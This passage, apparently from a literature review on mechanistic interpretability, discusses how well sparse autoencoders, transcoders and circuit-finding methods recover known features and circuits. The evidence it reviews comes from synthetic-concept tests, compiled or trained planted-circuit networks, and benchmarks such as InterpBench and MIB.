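Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how readers interpret common verbs. "Encodes", for example, can imply that the information has a causal role or only that it can be decoded. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

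They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change to one run of a deterministic network, because researchers can rerun the jailbroken prompt with the changed activation and see whether the model refuses. It is harder to verify that the change shows "what would have happened if the model had recognised the request as harmful", because researchers then need to know which part of the activation represents that recognition and what to hold fixed.

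### A test with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that correlate with a known concept also control it. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They repeated some sentences to control how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

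Each concept was matched to the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly. Supervised probes did better than SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders did best or nearly best, and their scores stayed steady as the correlation rose.

The SAEs separated the concepts well by another measure. Most features predicted only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept almost perfectly from the full set of features. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

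Mueller and colleagues then set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure how much each concept changed. *Selectivity* is the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the total size of the changes in the others. A score of 0.29 means the other concepts together changed more than three times as much as the intended one.

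| Method | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These averages were low even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in training, and stronger correlations didn't consistently lower them. Some individual features were much more selective.

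When the researchers changed two features together, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of the two separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. Two features can therefore act independently even though each changes several concepts.

A feature's correlation with one concept is therefore a poor guide to its outgoing edges in a circuit. The side effects may be large partly because the interventions were, since five times the highest activation is far outside the normal range. The four concepts are properties of the sentences, and nobody knows whether either model computes with one variable for each of them, so the study can't show whether the SAEs found the variables the models use.

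### Networks with planted circuits

A more direct test uses a network built to contain a chosen circuit. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so the network's circuit is known exactly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), a method based on SAEs ranked every query, key and value component in the circuit above every one outside it, for all four compiled programs. This perfect score measures how well the method finds components, not whether the SAE recovered the program's variables. Tracr also gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, which avoids superposition.

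In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic networks by training 86 transformers to implement known circuits. They trained each model so that swapping the activations of a component in the circuit would change the output as the same swap would in the planned algorithm, while swapping those of any other component would leave the output unchanged. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns masks over components. Basic edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC.

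These scores concern attention heads and MLP layers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models could also test methods for finding features, but they left this out because each model performs one task and has too few features to show superposition.

Tests on components don't have to depend on the choice of axes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a model that predicts which edges of the component graph belong to a circuit from inputs that include activations and gradients. If we change a component's axes with an invertible matrix T, its activation a becomes Ta and its gradient g becomes (Tᵀ)⁻¹g. Their dot product stays the same, so a method can use it without knowing which directions are features.

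When the parts are fixed, researchers can find the correct answer by experiment. *FlyHack* (2026) tests a vision model constrained by a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in a brain. Intervening on each connection separately gave a complete ranking of their effects. Edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, placed only about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its own top 20, even when it used matching interventions. The mismatch comes from the approximation, since the correct ranking doesn't depend on any features.

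Testing whether a method recovers a network's features requires knowing those features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is therefore exactly a sparse sum of known directions. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then compared each true direction with the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

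The SAE could have represented the true dictionary exactly, but training didn't find it. The SAE was trained only on the layer's output, while the transcoder was trained to compute that output from the layer's input. This supports using the network's computation to find its features. But Korznikov and colleagues judged circuits by whether their neurons could reproduce a prediction and whether removing those neurons destroyed the prediction. They didn't compare the circuits with a planted graph.

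Accurate outputs don't guarantee a correct graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that computes a Boolean function in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder can replace these steps with direct connections from the inputs to the later results, so a path A → B → C becomes A → B and A → C. The usual sparsity penalty can encourage this, because it increases less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature activates. The graph then predicts the wrong result for an intervention on B.

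*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) comes closer to scoring variables and structure separately. Abdullah X trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process that moves between four hidden states. One test measured how well a probe could recover the state probabilities from a model's activations, and another measured how well clusters of activations recovered the probabilities of moving between states. A third swapped activations to see whether the clusters affected the output as expected.

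Training reduced the error in the transition probabilities recovered from the models, more clearly when the sequences gave less evidence about the state. With clear evidence, the average error was 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for untrained ones. With less evidence, the errors were 0.221 and 0.271. The probe did no better on trained models than on untrained ones in either case. However, the planted structure belongs to the process that generated the data. Its transitions also connect values of one variable over time, whereas a circuit's edges connect different variables.

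General benchmarks also treat finding circuits and finding causal variables as separate goals. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) has a track for each. Attribution and mask-training methods did best on circuits. On variables, supervised distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), nonlinear methods did substantially better on the variable track, although a flexible map may compute part of the algorithm itself. The circuit track scores how well circuits of different sizes reproduce a model's behaviour, and several different circuits can do this equally well.

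No published test seems to score both a recovered feature graph and the recovered features against known answers in the same trained language model. Korznikov and colleagues' model could make such a test possible because its neurons and weights are known. Researchers could calculate how neurons in different layers affect one another, then check whether a learned dictionary reproduces those connections even where its directions are wrong.
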